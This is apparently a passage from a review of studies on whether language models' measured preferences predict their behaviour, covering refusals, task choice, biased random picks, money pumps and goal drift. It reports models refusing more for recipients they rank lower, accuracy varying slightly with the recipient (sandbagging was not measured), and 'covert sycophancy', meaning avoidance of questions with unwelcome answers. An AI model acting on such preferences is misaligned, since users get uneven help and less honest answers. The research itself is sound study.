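It would be surprising if they were much lower, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model could answer both the same way just by picking the causes people tend to admire. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which the researchers admit may have given models permission to use their own preferences.

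Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a question to get a usable answer, and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 between recipients' preference ranks and their ranks by number of retries. Preferences may not cause the refusals, because training that makes a model cautious about controversial organizations could both lower them in its ranking and make it refuse to discuss them.

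Test scores are a better check, because the right answers don't depend on who benefits. The researchers had models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, from a benchmark called BoolQ. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate the more they preferred the recipient, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.

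Those correlations depend only on the order of the recipients, so they make the effect sound larger than it is. The differences in accuracy were below one percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on benchmarks of complex tasks in which a model acts as an agent, but those benchmarks have far fewer tasks than BoolQ has questions, so they could easily miss an effect that small. The researchers also say they did not directly measure sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

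### Random choices and persistence

Betley and colleagues found stronger effects when a model could favor an option without giving a wrong answer. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, such as hiking and deer hunting, from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles couldn't agree on which of two activities to do and asked the model to pick one completely at random.

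The models mostly picked the activities they had rated higher. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time to a millionth of a second, which should be enough to make a random choice. GPT-5.5 checked the time in every response but often decided which activity the number stood for after seeing it. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation was 0.14.

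The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the user, so the researchers collected separate ratings of that. The models' own preferences usually explained the picks better than these ratings did, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest reasoning setting. The two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out this possibility. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 showed no bias.

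An exploratory experiment came closer to measuring effort. Betley and colleagues asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more often for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each correlation is based on about 15 recipients, it has to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, and only Claude's is clearly above that.

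Even that result might reflect a milder form of refusal. The researchers left out the runs in which a model refused, but a model with doubts about a recipient might instead have given up early. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, even though they chose from the same recipients as in the other runs. Having a choice therefore seems to have increased their effort beyond what their liking for the recipient would explain.

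### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues make the best case that models have preferences about their own work. They tested 20 models, which had to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same length of output, the models were generally more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

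The researchers call this tedium aversion, and they argue that developers are unlikely to have trained it in deliberately, because customers want AI to do tedious work. A model could also choose the shorter list because it is more likely to get all of it right. A long list of conversions has many chances for error, while an extra metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. Giving the model a calculator, or tedious tasks that it never gets wrong, would help separate these explanations.

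When models chose which of two questions to answer, they tended to avoid those with unwelcome answers. A question that a model labeled as likely to have an answer the user wouldn't want to hear scored 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar question, so the model would choose it over the other only about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving bad news but doesn't flatter anyone. They acknowledge that other features of these questions could explain the avoidance.

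When models were free to write anything, another language model labeled 84 percent of their essays "contemplative". The researchers then used a language model to create questions that would lead to similar writing. These were almost every model's favorite questions, and models strongly preferred them to real questions from Quora. This is a rare case in which free behavior predicts later choices. However, models also prefer well-written questions, and the generated questions may be better written than the public's. Having the same language model rewrite the Quora questions would show how much of the preference is due to writing quality.

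Among professional tasks, the models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate. The experimenters stopped each response after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose. Unlike a choice between a kayak and a horse, these choices determine what a model does next. But Wang and colleagues do not report whether the models work harder or better on tasks they prefer, so Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's.

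Measured preferences therefore seem to predict which option a model picks or recommends, and sometimes whether it refuses. They have little or no effect on how well it does an assigned task. Post-training may explain the difference, because developers reward good work on every task, whoever benefits, but leave more room for a model's own preferences when several answers are acceptable.

### Inferring priorities from decisions

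Another approach is to start from a model's decisions and work out what priorities would explain them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical cases. A model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it estimated the probability p that the patient was ill. The researchers assumed that the model tries to minimize expected cost:

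$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

Here c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN is the cost of missing an illness, and c_D is the cost of deferring. If these are 1, 4 and 0.5, the model should diagnose when p is above 50 percent, rule the illness out when p is below 12.5 percent, and defer in between. The researchers found the costs that best fitted each model's decisions, allowing for random error, and also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs predicted the model's actual decision.

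| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

A model's stated priorities are therefore a poor guide to its decisions. All four models exaggerated how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. The comparison favors the inferred costs, however, because the researchers tested them against the same decisions they were derived from. Some of the matches may also be trivial. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring would match those decisions without revealing much about how the models weigh the two errors.

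The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When the researchers gave a model a probability, even one it had estimated earlier, it deferred less, so the inferred cost of deferring rose. If the model's priorities were fixed, adding a number it could already produce should not have changed how often it deferred.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and some decisions moved the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much these instructions would improve the decisions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements when they used the costs in the instructions, and 0.91 when they used the costs the model had actually adopted. The adopted costs are thus a useful description of a model's decisions under one prompt, even if they don't carry over to another.

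Models also show different preferences in games than in questionnaires. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment. The weights were higher when models answered standard one-off questions than when they played strategic games, so a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have expected the models to play more generously and with more concern for the environment than they did.

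### Exploiting a cycle

If an agent acts on cyclic preferences, a trader can in theory take its money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses this possibility to argue that such preferences are irrational. One example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate starts with contract A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange:

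1. The candidate pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. The candidate pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. The candidate pays $20 to exchange B for A.

The candidate has the original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over.

Chadwick and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025. According to Andrews, they showed that money pumps can exploit models' intransitive preferences and that Dutch books can exploit their inconsistent probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a stock a 60 percent chance of rising and a 50 percent chance of not rising. If the model is willing to bet at those odds, a trader can charge it 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the stock rises and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 either way, so the model loses 10 cents.

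*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee from models' forecasts about stock returns. It found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had more complicated logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse. The guaranteed profit measures inconsistency in beliefs, but this matters for preferences too, because an agent with perfectly coherent preferences will still make bad bets if its probabilities don't add up.

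A model can lose money to a trader without having cyclic preferences. If it decides whether to accept each offer by coin flip, it will still pay fees and sometimes end up where it started. Researchers could check for this by also offering the trades in the opposite order. The job candidate, whose preferences are cyclic, would refuse to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A, while the coin flipper would lose just as much on average in either direction.

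The same check works for a noisy ranking. Suppose a model's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and the fees are too small to affect them. The chance that it accepts all three trades is then

$$P(C \succ A)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(A \succ B)=P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

The left side is for the dean's order and the right side is for the opposite order. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, both sides equal about 6 percent. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why a model would complete the circle much more often in one direction than in the other.

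### Acting for a user over many steps

An agent that shops for someone can waste money even if its preferences contain no cycles. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user. The researchers excluded four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, because their data was so poor. These models tended to pick the first room regardless of its features, and some of their choices implied that they preferred higher prices.

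Position also affected one of the larger models. The published estimates imply that Llama 3.3 70B would be equally likely to choose either of two otherwise identical rooms only if the second cost about HK$960 less. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was only about HK$36. The larger models also tended to value the rooms' features more highly than real guests do, but the gap narrowed when the prompt described a user who had previously chosen cheaper rooms.

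An agent can make a poor choice because of its priorities or because it can't do the task. Some economists separate these causes with what they call litmus tests. A model does a task with conflicting objectives, then repeats it with a single, clearly specified objective. If it also fails with the single objective, its choices in the original task are weak evidence of its priorities.

Long tasks add the risk of goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it started with. In 2025, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, which used the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Because the experimenters assigned the goal, the study tested how well agents follow an instruction over time, not whether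 their own preferences last.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities barely changed as they added more records of software work to the prompt, but the model only read those records. A more direct test would have an agent do the work itself and measure its preferences at intervals, asking the questions in copies of the conversation so that they don't affect the work. If the agent's choices while working changed but its measured preferences stayed the same, those preferences would be a poor guide to what it does over a long task.
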